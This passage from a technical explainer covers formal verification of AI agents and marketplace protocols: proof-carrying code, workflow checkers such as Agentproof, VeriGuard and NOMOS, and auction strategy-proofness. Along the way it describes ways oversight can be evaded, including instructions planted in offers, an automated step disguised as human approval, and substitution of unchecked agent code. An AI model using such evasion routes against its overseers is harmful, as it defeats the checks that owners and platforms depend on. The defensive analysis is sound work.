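4. The recipient can then run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

The tools compute the condition by working backwards through the program. In the tent purchase, let *d* be the customer's debt and *p* the price, and let the policy require that *d* = 0 at the end. A payment reduces *d* by *p*, so before line 6 the condition is

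(domestic ⟹ *d* − *p* = 0) ∧ (foreign ⟹ *d* = 0).

The arrival of the goods at line 5 sets *d* to *p*, so before line 5 the condition becomes

(domestic ⟹ *p* − *p* = 0) ∧ (foreign ⟹ *p* = 0).

The first half is always true, but the second requires every foreign merchant to give the tent away, which nobody can prove. If the developer deletes the condition in line 6, only *p* − *p* = 0 remains, and the proof is trivial.

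The proof is tied to the program because the platform itself computes the condition. If someone restores the old line 6 after the developer writes the proof, the platform will compute the unprovable condition and the attached proof will fail. A changed program might still pass, but then it also obeys the policy. The method therefore doesn't need a signature to show who wrote the program.

Necula's guarantee applies to the program's state when it ends, but doesn't ensure that it ends. A customer that receives the tent and then loops forever without paying would pass the check. A marketplace would also need a proof that the program reaches the payment, preferably within a fixed number of steps. Necula's examples were small pieces of machine code that had to use memory correctly, which are much simpler than a complete purchasing agent.

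Writing proofs used to require scarce experts, but AI systems can now do much of this work. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI coding agents wrote security software together with the annotations that a proof tool needs. The tool returned an error, often with a counterexample, for anything it couldn't prove. Nobody had to trust the coding agents, because a successful proof holds for all inputs. The method also included weaker checks, such as trying the software with independent programs, to catch faults that the proofs didn't cover.

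Some authors use the name "proof-carrying" more loosely. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a prototype in which agents repair a company's data pipelines using correctness checks inspired by proof-carrying code. Such checks can catch errors in a particular repair, but a platform shouldn't treat them as proofs about all possible inputs.

### Remote agents and secret code

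In Necula's scheme, the recipient runs the same program it checked. But a marketplace agent usually runs on its owner's servers, so a dishonest owner could submit the corrected customer agent for checking and then run the version that doesn't pay foreign merchants.

The platform can prevent this by hosting the agents itself. It can also use remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If the fingerprint matches that of the checked program and the platform trusts the hardware, the platform knows which program is running. After every update, the developer must supply a new proof and the platform must compare fingerprints again.

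Many vendors won't hand over their code. The customer program contains its owner's limit of 150 euros, and a merchant that discovered this limit could charge 150 euros for the tent instead of 120. Proof-carrying code lets a vendor send machine code and keep the more readable source code private, but anyone who analyses the machine code can still find the limit. An independent firm could examine the code under a confidentiality agreement, but then the other parties would have to trust that firm.

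*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic certificate to an action, showing that the action satisfies a published rule. A zero-knowledge version does this without revealing the private data behind the proof. For example, a customer's agent could show that a payment is within its owner's budget without disclosing the budget. The proposal doesn't restrict how a developer builds the agent, but a certificate covers only the action it accompanies, so it can't show how the agent will act later.

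### Why a language model resists proof

A customer program built around a language model might be a loop that gives the model the conversation so far and sends whatever the model returns. This code has no equivalent of line 6 to inspect. Whether the agent pays depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, and on instructions in ordinary language. A cautious static checker has to assume that the model can return any text, so it immediately finds a path on which the agent never pays.

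A model with fixed weights and a limited input length can receive only finitely many inputs, so Rice's theorem isn't the main obstacle to proving its properties. In principle, someone could try every input, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different inputs of just 100 tokens. Even a complete list of the model's replies wouldn't settle which of them count as an *accept*.

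The developer can avoid much of the problem by giving the model fewer decisions. Suppose the model only chooses whether to buy, and ordinary code handles the rest:

```
3  if model(offer) is not "accept": send reject(order 17), stop
4  send accept(order 17)
5  receive goods(order 17)
6  send payment(order 17, price)
```

The checker again follows both branches at line 3 and finds no unpaid debt. The proof holds whatever the model returns, even if an attacker has planted instructions in the offer, as long as the model can't send messages or payments any other way. But the model might accept an offer of 900 euros for the tent, and the code would then pay it. The agent also can't improvise, such as by negotiating a discount for a damaged tent.

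### Agentproof and workflow graphs

Many developers already build agents as graphs whose steps are model calls, tool calls, branches or human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts these graphs from agents built with four frameworks, including LangGraph, and checks them before the agents run.

Six structural checks find problems in the graph, such as steps with no way forward and loops that can never reach an exit. In one example, a developer added a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgot to connect it to the step that sends them. Agentproof returned the path from the start of the workflow to the unconnected drafting step. An optional check tests whether a person must approve every use of a sensitive tool. It deletes all human steps from the graph and searches for a path to the tool. Any path it finds bypasses approval.

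Agentproof can also check rules about the order of steps. It turns each rule into a small state machine and explores pairs of workflow steps and rule states, much as the checker for the tent customer explored pairs of lines and debts. A workflow with 12 steps and a rule with two states have at most 24 pairs. Structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps.

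Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural defects in five of them. Ten had no human approval step, though some of these did such harmless work that approval was arguably unnecessary. The test shows that Agentproof finds the kinds of faults it targets, but it doesn't measure how common those faults are in real agents.

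The tool could still approve the customer that never pays foreign merchants. The state machine for its rule "*goods* → F *payment*" reports a violation only if *goods* occurs again before a *payment*, although the rule appears to require an eventual payment. On the foreign branch, the goods arrive once and the program stops at a normal exit, so neither this rule nor the structural checks detect a fault. The tool could catch this without further exploration by also reporting any path that reaches an exit while a payment is still due.

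One of the sample policies has a similar problem. It is meant to require approval for a software deployment, but it has the form "*deploy* → F *approve*", so an approval that comes after the deployment satisfies it. The check that deletes human steps suits this purpose much better.

Agentproof doesn't examine what the model writes. It also explores branches that may be impossible in practice, which can cause false alarms. Its results no longer hold if an agent changes its workflow while running. For LangGraph, it recognises human steps by looking for "human" in their names, so a dishonest developer could pass off an automated step as a human one by naming it that way.

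### VeriGuard and proved policy code

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and prove properties of the code that guards its actions. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a written security request into a Python function that allows or blocks actions. The model also writes a contract for the function, with preconditions *C*pre that must hold before it runs and postconditions *C*post that must hold afterwards.

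The system first asks the user about ambiguities in the request, or chooses the most plausible reading if nobody is available. It then generates tests and revises the function until it passes them. Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

{*C*pre} *policy* {*C*post}.

The proof shows that if the preconditions hold when the function starts, the postconditions hold when it ends. For a purchasing agent, a postcondition might be that the function returns "allow" only if the amount is at most 200 euros or a manager has approved the payment. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

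Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four language models on a benchmark of attacks against agents. On average, 50 to 64% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A simpler defence, which asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack but interfered more with the agents' work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler defence.

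These results don't show how much the proofs helped. When the team added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added formal verification. A proof might still prevent a rare error that the benchmark doesn't contain.

The proof shows that the function satisfies its contract, but a language model wrote both. If the model misreads "200 euros per month" as "200 euros per payment" in both places, Nagini can verify the function even though it enforces the wrong limit. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users have to check whether the contract matches what they intended.

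At run time, another language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's messages, and it may guess a value the messages don't contain. In an example from VeriGuard's own instructions, the text names one recipient of an email as "Dona Jhonson" without giving an address, but the expected output contains dona@example.com. Even a function proved correct would then be checking a guessed address. For payments, a platform should take the amount and the account number directly from the structured request.

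### NOMOS and compiled rules

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) also starts from a written policy but restricts the form of the rules so that checking them doesn't require a prover. A language model may only combine conditions from a fixed list with tools that exist on the system. For example, it turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the cabin is basic economy. The model makes five attempts, and the compiler keeps only the rules that most of them produce.

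Before this vote, the compiler checks every proposed rule using the tools' published inputs and two tables that a person prepared. One table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the inputs each condition needs.

| Defect | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Users must log in before any tool runs, including the tools that log them in | Exempt the login tools |
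| The rule requires confirmation for harmless lookups | A user must approve a check of a flight's status | Apply the rule only to tools that change something |
| The condition needs an input that the tool doesn't have | A rule about a booking guards a tool that takes no booking number | Remove that tool from the rule |
| No tool can satisfy the condition | A login rule on a system without login tools | Reject the rule |

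If *T* is the set of tools that a rule guards and *E* is the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, replacing *T* with *T* \ *E* fixes the login problem. Structural defects affected 37% of the 79 rules proposed for an airline's customer service policy and 13% of the 53 proposed for a retailer's policy. After the compiler had also merged duplicates, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the retailer.

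Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They used separate, handwritten rules to count violations among the calls that changed something, such as a booking.

| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | NOMOS, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed something | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
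| Tasks completed in a single attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither change in single-attempt success was statistically significant, but the airline agent became significantly more reliable when it had to succeed in two, three or four attempts at the same task. In the retail tests, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two policy clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

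The checks establish that each rule can operate, which is much weaker than proving that it expresses the policy. One telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The compiler produced a structurally sound rule that blocked payment requests *while* a bill was overdue. The team found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. A marketplace could do the same with past purchases, though a new platform wouldn't have any.

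The compiler checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that block each other. For example, one rule might forbid a credit check until the customer has logged in, while the other forbids the login until the credit check is complete. Both pass because neither rule blocks the tool that satisfies its own condition.

Repairs can also make a gate too strict. In the Slack tests of AgentDojo, the collection of planted-instruction attacks, one repair reduced the attacks the agent carried out from 15 in 105 runs to none. But the agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the repaired rule also blocked legitimate actions whose targets the user had not named.

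### A proof for each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) adapts proof-carrying code to agents that nobody can inspect. The agent supplies a proof for each action instead of one for its whole program. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock. The sandbox's software is open, and both parties verify the sandbox by remote attestation before they sign a contract. For every tool call, the Airlock uses the contract, a model of the tool and the information visible to the agent to work out what the agent must prove. It makes the call only if a small checker accepts the proof.

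Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent with a budget of 2,000 euros. If the agent has already committed *s* euros and wants to book a hotel for at most *m* euros including fees, it must prove that

*s* + *m* ≤ 2,000.

After a first booking of 900 euros, it can prove this for 1,100 euros but not for 1,101. Hotels must also have a rating of at least 7 from a language model that both sides chose in advance. In an example session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet. The required statement is false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the booking. The hotel then gets a rating of 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating.

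Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's conditions hold throughout for any agent, including a malicious one, and formalised the result in the proof language Lean. The proof requires no knowledge of the agent's weights, prompts or code, but it does require accurate models of the tools. If the payment service can charge more than the amount in the booking, the agent may exceed the budget despite a correct proof.

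The contract can also omit something the family wanted. If it requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, the agent can satisfy every condition and deliver a useless trip. A hotel could write its description so that the language model rates the hotel highly. If an outside company runs the agent's model, that company receives any private data the agent sends to the model, even though every tool call has a proof.

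A platform that used the Airlock for every transaction could admit agents without inspecting their code. But an agent that can't find a proof can't act, even if the action is harmless. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet measured how often agents would find proofs in time or what resources this would take.

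## Checking the outcomes a protocol can produce

If a protocol's rules let a purchase end with the merchant unpaid, even well-written agents that follow those rules may produce that outcome. A designer can check for such outcomes before any agent joins the platform.

### Possible endings

A reachability check explores every state a protocol can reach and lists those in which an execution can end. After the *accept* in the tent purchase, there are four possible states, depending on whether the merchant has sent the goods and whether the customer has paid. If both agents always do their part, the execution can end only after both have done so. If either agent may stop at any time, it can end in any of the four states.

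| Goods sent | Payment sent | The customer ends up with | The merchant ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 120 euros | The tent |
| Yes | No | The tent and 120 euros | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Nothing | The tent and 120 euros |
| Yes | Yes | The tent | 120 euros |

To rule out the two unfair endings, the designer could have the platform hold the money. The customer pays the platform, the merchant ships, and the platform pays the merchant when the carrier confirms delivery. If no confirmation arrives within ten days, the platform refunds the customer. A search of this version still finds a bad ending. If the merchant ships on day nine and the parcel arrives on day eleven, the platform has already refunded the customer, who ends up with both the tent and the money. The designer could fix this by allowing a refund only if the carrier has no parcel for the order.

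These searches are easy for small protocols. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 20 such facts can give about a million states, which a model checker can still handle.

### Whether the roles can carry out the protocol

A protocol describes the whole exchange, but each agent sees only the messages it sends or receives. A protocol is *enactable* if the agents produce the specified behaviour when each follows its own part, without extra messages. *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-message example that can fail.

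Alice books Bob's apartment on a rental platform and then finds a better one, which belongs to Carol. Under the platform's rules, she must cancel the old booking before she reserves another apartment for the same dates, or pay for one night. She sends Bob the cancellation and then sends Carol the reservation, but the reservation arrives first, so the platform charges her.

Alice took "before" to mean the order in which she sent the messages, but the platform also checked the order in which they arrived. Whether the protocol works depends on what "before" means and how the platform delivers messages.

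| How messages arrive | Alice must send the cancellation first | Bob must receive the cancellation before Carol receives the reservation | Bob must receive the cancellation before Alice sends the reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message arrives before anyone sends another | Works | Works | Works |
| In the order of sending, across all agents | Works | Works | Fails |
| In the order of sending, for each sender | Works | Works | Fails |
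| In the order of sending, for each receiver | Works | Fails | Fails |
| In order for each receiver if one message could have influenced the other | Works | Fails | Fails |
| In any order | Works | Fails | Fails |

Formally, let *P* be the set of executions that the protocol permits, given a meaning of "before" and a type of delivery. Let *D* be the set of executions that the separate roles can produce with that delivery. The protocol is strongly enactable if *D* = *P* and weakly enactable if *D* ⊆ *P*. With weak enactability, the agents never break the protocol but can't produce everything it permits. If messages can arrive in any order, *D* for Alice's protocol contains three executions:

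- Alice sends the cancellation, Bob receives it, Alice sends the reservation, Carol receives it.
- Alice sends both messages, Bob receives the cancellation, Carol receives the reservation.
- Alice sends both messages, Carol receives the reservation, Bob receives the cancellation.

If Bob has to receive his message before Carol receives hers, the last execution is outside *P*, so the protocol isn't even weakly enactable.

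Agents that call each other directly over A2A have no shared queue, so a designer shouldn't rely on messages to different agents arriving in order. In a safer protocol, Bob would confirm the cancellation, and Alice would wait for his confirmation before writing to Carol. This works with any delivery order, but the extra message makes it a different protocol.

A protocol can also fail when it leaves a choice to two agents. If either the customer can accept an *offer* or the merchant can withdraw it, but not both, the two messages can cross. Ferrando and colleagues found that such a choice fails under every meaning of "before" they considered, unless each message arrives before anyone can send another. A choice that belongs to one agent, such as whether to write to Bob or to Carol, worked in all their tests. The designer could therefore have the merchant decide by confirming or refusing each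 *accept*.

Ferrando and colleagues wrote a program of about 300 lines that performs these checks. Their published results cover eight protocols with only one or two messages per execution, so they don't show how well the program handles a realistic purchase.

### When agents pursue their own interests

An enactable protocol can still lead to a bad outcome if the agents have reasons to stop partway. Suppose the tent is worth 150 euros to the customer, and giving it up and shipping it costs the merchant 90. After the *accept*, each decides whether to keep its side of the deal without knowing what the other will do, and nobody punishes a breach. The table lists the customer's gain first and the merchant's second, in euros.

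| | Merchant ships | Merchant withholds the tent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | 30, 30 | −120, 120 |
| Customer withholds payment | 150, −90 | 0, 0 |

The customer gains more by not paying, whatever the merchant does, and the merchant likewise gains more by not shipping. Withholding is therefore a *dominant strategy* for both, meaning a best choice whatever the others do. As a result, they don't trade, although both would gain if they did.

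Now suppose each agent loses a deposit of 150 euros if it withholds when the other performs. If the merchant ships, the customer gains 30 euros by paying and nothing by withholding. If the customer pays, the merchant gains 30 euros by shipping and loses 30 by withholding. Performing is now the better choice for an agent that expects the other to perform. But an agent that expects the other to withhold should still withhold, and if both withhold, neither loses its deposit.

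Game theorists call a combination of strategies a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. With the deposit, the purchase has two such equilibria, one in which both agents perform and one in which neither does, so the deposit makes a successful trade possible but doesn't ensure it.

### Publishing a recommended equilibrium

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015) point out in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* that games generally have more than one Nash equilibrium, that agents need to coordinate to reach one, and that even finding one can take too much computation. These are particular problems on an open platform, where an agent may arrive without having seen the protocol before.

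The platform can help by publishing the protocol in a machine-readable language together with a recommended equilibrium. A newcomer then only has to check the recommendation:

1. It reads the rules and calculates what each agent gains if all of them follow the recommendation.
2. It picks one agent and tries every other strategy for that agent while the rest follow the recommendation.
3. If the agent would gain from any of these strategies, the recommendation isn't an equilibrium. If not, the newcomer repeats the test for the next agent.

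If *n* agents have *k* strategies each, there are *k*ⁿ combinations that might be equilibria, but checking one of them takes only *n*(*k* − 1) comparisons. With 10 agents and 100 strategies each, that is 990 comparisons instead of a search through 10²⁰ combinations.

The check can still be slow when a protocol has many steps, because a strategy specifies a choice for every situation the agent might face. With 20 situations and two options in each, an agent has over a million strategies. A designer may therefore prefer to recommend an equilibrium that is easy to check.

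The newcomer also has to know what every outcome is worth to every agent. In the tent purchase, the merchant would have to know that the customer values the tent at 150 euros, which the customer would like to hide. And the check considers only one agent changing its strategy at a time, so two agents might still gain by changing theirs together.

Agents also need to expect each other to follow the recommendation. Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos (2008) note in *Abstractions for Model-Checking Game-theoretic Properties of Auctions* that agents can expect this only if the equilibrium is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Publishing the equilibrium helps, but an agent learns nothing from the publication if its developer never built in the check.

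### A sealed-bid auction

In some protocols, an agent can choose well without knowing what the others want. One example is the second-price sealed-bid auction, also called a Vickrey auction. Each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at *v* and wins at price *p* gains *v* − *p*, and a loser gains nothing. The auction is strategy-proof because bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy.

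In *A Proof-Carrying Code Approach to Certificate Auction Mechanisms*, Bai, Tadjouddine and colleagues prove this by comparing six cases. For a bidder who values the item at 8 euros, the cases might look like this.

| Bid instead of 8 | Highest rival bid | Gain from this bid | Gain from bidding 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) |
| 10 | 5 | 3 (wins, pays 5) | 3 (wins, pays 5) |
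| 10 | 9 | −1 (wins, pays 9) | 0 (loses) |
| 6 | 5 | 3 (wins, pays 5) | 3 (wins, pays 5) |
| 6 | 9 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) |
| 6 | 7 | 0 (loses) | 1 (wins, pays 7) |

These numbers illustrate general cases. Bidding above or below 8 changes the result only if the highest rival bid lies between 8 and the bidder's own bid. A bidder who bid too high then wins at a loss, and one who bid too low misses a chance to buy for less than 8. Otherwise, the result is the same as bidding 8, because the price depends on the rivals' bids.

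Under first-price rules, the winner pays its own bid. A checking tool can test the same claim by calculating *u*\*, the gain from a truthful bid, and *u*, the gain from some other bid, and looking for a case in which *u*\* ≥ *u* is false. It might return this counterexample:

| | Truthful bid | Alternative bid |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 8 | 8 |
| Highest rival bid | 5 | 5 |
| Own bid | 8 | 6 |
| Price paid | 8 | 6 |
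| Gain | *u*\* = 0 | *u* = 2 |

The counterexample proves that truthful bidding isn't always best, but it doesn't show what to bid instead, because choosing a good bid under first-price rules requires guessing what rivals will bid. A bid of 6 is the best whole-number bid against a rival who bids 5, but it loses to a rival who bids 6.50, and in that case a bid of 7 would have gained 1 euro.

Groups can manipulate even a strategy-proof auction. Suppose three bidders value the item at 8, 7 and 3 euros. If all are truthful, the first wins and pays 7. If the second agrees to stay out, the price falls to 3, and the two can share the 4 euros saved. A seller can drive up the price by registering a second agent under another name and having it bid 7, which is easy on a platform with free registration. A proof of strategy-proofness covers only one bidder's choice of bid, so designers have to check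 protection against collusion and false names separately.

### From billions of combinations to 21 cases

Checking every combination of bids quickly becomes difficult as the number of bidders grows. If each bidder can bid any whole number from 0 to 10, *n* bidders have 11ⁿ possible combinations.

| Bidders | Combinations of bids |
|---|---|
| 2 | 121 |
| 3 | 1,331 |
| 5 | 161,051 |
| 10 | 25,937,424,601 |

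This counts the combinations for one fixed value of the item. A full check has to repeat the search for every value a bidder might have.

Tadjouddine and colleagues tested the second-price auction with SPIN, the model checker that MABLE's compiler also used. They had SPIN calculate a bidder's gain from a truthful bid and from other bids, and report a failure if a truthful bid ever gained less than another bid. With bids from 0 to 1,000, the check took 1.2 seconds for 100 bidders and 8.3 seconds for 600. With 700 bidders, it ran out of memory on a computer with 2 gigabytes.

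These runs can't have tried every combination one by one, since 600 bidders have 1,001⁶⁰⁰ of them. They also used a SPIN option that saves memory by storing only a few bits for each state, so SPIN can wrongly treat a new state as already visited and skip it. The results are therefore weaker evidence than those of an exhaustive search.

The team then simplified the model in two ways. One is program slicing, which deletes every line that can't affect the property being checked. For example, when SPIN checks the first bidder's gain in a two-bidder auction, slicing removes the lines that calculate the second bidder's gain.

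The other simplification replaces exact bids with their relation to the bidder's value *v*. A bid can be higher than *v*, equal to *v* or lower than *v*. The bidder under test has these three options. For the rivals, the model records only which kinds of bid occur among them:

- only higher, only equal or only lower bids
- higher and equal, higher and lower, or equal and lower bids
- all three kinds

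This gives 3 × 7 = 21 cases, regardless of how many rivals there are or how high they can bid. The check took 0.31 seconds and 3.65 megabytes of memory. Adding slicing reduced this to 0.25 seconds and 3.02 megabytes.

A simplified model is useful only if it is *sound*, meaning that any property that holds in the model also holds in the real auction. But the model loses detail. In the first-price example, the truthful bid gains 0 and the other bid gains 2, and the model records both gains only as "lower than 8". A tool that treated them as equal would miss the counterexample. A tool that instead explores both possible results of the comparison may report a failure that no actual bids could cause. Tadjouddine and colleagues accept such false alarms, so someone has to test each counterexample with real numbers.

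The 21 cases are for an auction of a single item. With *m* items, the number rises to 21ᵐ, which is about 4 million for 5 items and 17 trillion for 10. *Abstracting and verifying strategy-proofness for auction mechanisms* (Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos, 2009) extended the work to a combinatorial auction, in which bidders can bid on several items as a bundle, but only to one whose rules keep the computation manageable.

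SPIN can't find such a simplification, so a person has to devise one for each type of auction. The auction house could publish it with the rules, and visiting agents could run the short check themselves. The agents would also need assurance that the simplification is sound, because a badly chosen one could cause the check to miss a real counterexample.

### Strategy logic

Many auctions have several rounds, so bidders need a plan for each stage instead of a single bid. Strategy logic is a formal language for stating what agents can achieve by choosing such plans. Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, in *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design*, use a version with numbers, so that a formula can compare gains. For example, strategy *s* is dominant for agent *a* if, for every alternative strategy *t* and all strategies *r* of the other agents,

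*u*ₐ(*t*, *r*) ≤ *u*ₐ(*s*, *r*).

A model checker can evaluate a property of an auction, written in a formal language, on a graph of the auction. The language can express that no agent loses by taking part, that the item goes to the bidder who values it most, or that the payments cover the costs. One example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step until someone bids. An agent can always wait and gain nothing, so no agent has to accept a loss.

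Maubert and colleagues proved that if agents choose their actions by looking only at the current state, the memory needed for checking grows at most polynomially with the size of the graph and the formula, though the time can still grow exponentially. The graph can also be huge, since it has a starting state for each combination of the bidders' values. Ten bidders with 11 possible values each would need about 26 billion starting states.

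Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms*, add probabilities, which are necessary when bidders have only a rough idea of what others will pay. Suppose a bidder with a value of 8 faces one rival in a first-price auction. The rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the rival bids half of it. A bid of *b* up to 5 then wins with probability *b*/5, so the expected gain is

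(8 − *b*) × *b*/5.

The expected gain is highest at *b* = 4, where it equals 3.20 euros, while a truthful bid of 8 gains nothing. Bidding half of one's value is therefore an equilibrium if both bidders know these probabilities. But in the worst case, the known method for checking properties of this kind needs memory that grows as a triple exponential of the formula's length.

### Proofs and auction certificates

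Proof assistants can handle auctions that are too large or complicated for a model checker, although people usually have to help build the proof. Barthe and colleagues express truthfulness as a comparison of two runs of the same auction that differ only in whether one agent reports its true value. The auction is truthful if the agent never gains more by reporting a different value. When the auction or the rivals' values involve chance, they compare average gains instead.

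The proof holds for any number of bidders and any values, and once someone has built it, every agent can check it automatically. Barthe and colleagues used the method to verify a complex procedure that turns an ordinary program for allocating goods into an auction in which bidders do best, on average, by reporting their values truthfully. Their work included a proof for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price idea to several items by charging each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders.

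Bai and colleagues apply proof-carrying code to the auction's rules. The auctioneer publishes a specification with a proof written in Coq, a proof assistant, and a buyer's agent runs a small program that checks the proof. If a first-price auctioneer attaches the proof for a second-price auction, the check fails because the proof doesn't match the rules. The buyer's agent then shouldn't rely on the claim that truthful bidding is best.

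In this design, the buyer's agent gets the checking program from the auctioneer. A dishonest auctioneer could supply a program that accepts everything, so the agent should get the program from an independent source. The agent also needs to know the specification in advance, because it can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar auction from the certificate. The proofs assume that no two bidders submit the same bid.

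A certificate for the published rules doesn't show that the auctioneer's server follows them. Suppose the winner of a second-price auction bids 8 euros and the next bid is 5. The auctioneer can claim that the second-highest bid was 7.90 and collect 2.90 euros too much. To detect this, the winner needs evidence of the losing bids, such as signed copies that the auctioneer must disclose after the auction.

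### How language-model agents bargained

These proofs concern the gains from each strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, from August 2026, tests what language-model agents do under such rules. The researchers wrote rules for bargaining and a second-price auction as A2A message formats, and placed a message checker between the agents. If a message breaks a firm rule, such as one against showing a bid to other bidders before the auction closes, the checker returns it to the sender. It delivers messages that are allowed but suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the last one, but flags them. It also logs every message and verdict.

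In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other valued A at 1 and B at 2. If each takes all of the good it values more, they gain 400 points in total. If they split both goods equally, which may look fairer, they gain only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

The researchers used two models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 4 Scout, and ran 30 trials with each model in each condition. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the share of the maximum that agents achieved when they reached a deal.

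| Model | Condition | Deals reached | Average share of maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message formats | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed formats and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message formats | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
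| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed formats and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The checker made the results more consistent but hardly changed the average. For Llama 3.1, it reduced the standard deviation by almost half. The small reduction for Llama 4 Scout could easily be due to chance with 30 trials. Llama 3.1's averages were close to the 75% that an equal split would have given.

Some of the apparent failures in free conversation were measurement errors. When the researchers read the three trials in which Llama 3.1 seemed to fail, they found that the agents had reached a deal in two of them. The evaluation program had missed these deals because it counted an acceptance only if the word "ACCEPT" was on its own line. In the third trial, an agent had accepted its own proposal. The real success rate was therefore about 97%, so the benefit of fixed formats is smaller than it appears in the table.

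A checker of this kind can also obstruct ordinary bargaining. One rule forbids an agent to concede twice in a row without giving a reason, although many negotiators approach a compromise through a series of small concessions. An agent that manipulates its partner with a misleading argument can still pass every check, because its message has the right form.

### Efficient auctions with untruthful bids

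In the auction task, three agents bid for one item under second-price rules, with the checker switched on. If they valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, for example, the agent who valued it at 90 should win and pay 65. Each model ran 30 auctions.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Item went to the agent that valued it most | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Winner bid exactly its true value | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
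| Range of winning bids | 75 to 100 | 90 in every auction |

Every auction was efficient, so someone who looked only at the winners would have seen no difference between the models. The inaccurate bids did no harm because any bid above 65 would have won at the same price. But if a rival had bid 80, an agent with a value of 90 that bid 75 would have lost the auction and missed a gain of 10. If a rival had bid 95, an agent with the same value that bid 100 would have won and paid 5 more than the item was worth to it.

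The message checker couldn't have caught these bids, because a bid of 75 has the correct form and the checker has no access to the agent's true value for the item, which is 90. The researchers could measure truthfulness only because they had assigned the values. They recommend that the protocol check whether bids match values, but on a real marketplace this would require owners to reveal what they are willing to pay.

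In a third task, three agents with private costs had to divide five jobs at the lowest total cost. All three had to agree on exactly the same division, out of 243 possible ones, within six rounds. The researchers completed 24 of 30 planned trials with free conversation before they reached their usage limit. The agents agreed in only one of them, on a division that achieved 52.2% efficiency. Nobody had saved the conversations, so we can only guess why the other trials failed. The program gave agents the same strict instructions in every condition, so even a full set of trials couldn't have shown whether fixed formats help.

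### Why the proof doesn't predict the bids

The proof for second-price auctions shows that no other bid ever gains more than a truthful one. Concluding that an agent will bid truthfully also requires assuming that it understands the rules, knows what the item is worth to it, trusts the auctioneer and chooses the bid that serves it best. Barthe and colleagues likewise point out that the success of auctions in general depends on whether the designer has the right model of how participants behave.

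A language model may not meet these assumptions. It produces a bid as text, and its training may have favoured answers that sound prudent or agreeable over ones that maximise its gain. The researchers suggest that training models to please people might explain why agents concede too early or settle for equal splits, but they didn't test this in their experiments. Even a rational agent has little reason to bid exactly when it expects to win easily. In the auctions with values of 40, 65 and 90, a bid of 75 gained as much as a bid of 90.

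Some of the theory still holds when rivals bid badly. A bidder that values the item at 8 still can't do better than bidding 8, because the six cases cover every possible rival bid, including irrational ones. By contrast, a Nash equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be a best response only if the others play their equilibrium strategies too. Bad bids can also make the outcome inefficient. If an agent that values the item at 90 bids 75 and another bids its true value of 80, the item goes to the agent that values it less.

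An owner who wants truthful bids can limit the language model to estimating the item's value and have ordinary code bid that amount. The proof then applies to this agent to the extent that the estimate is correct.

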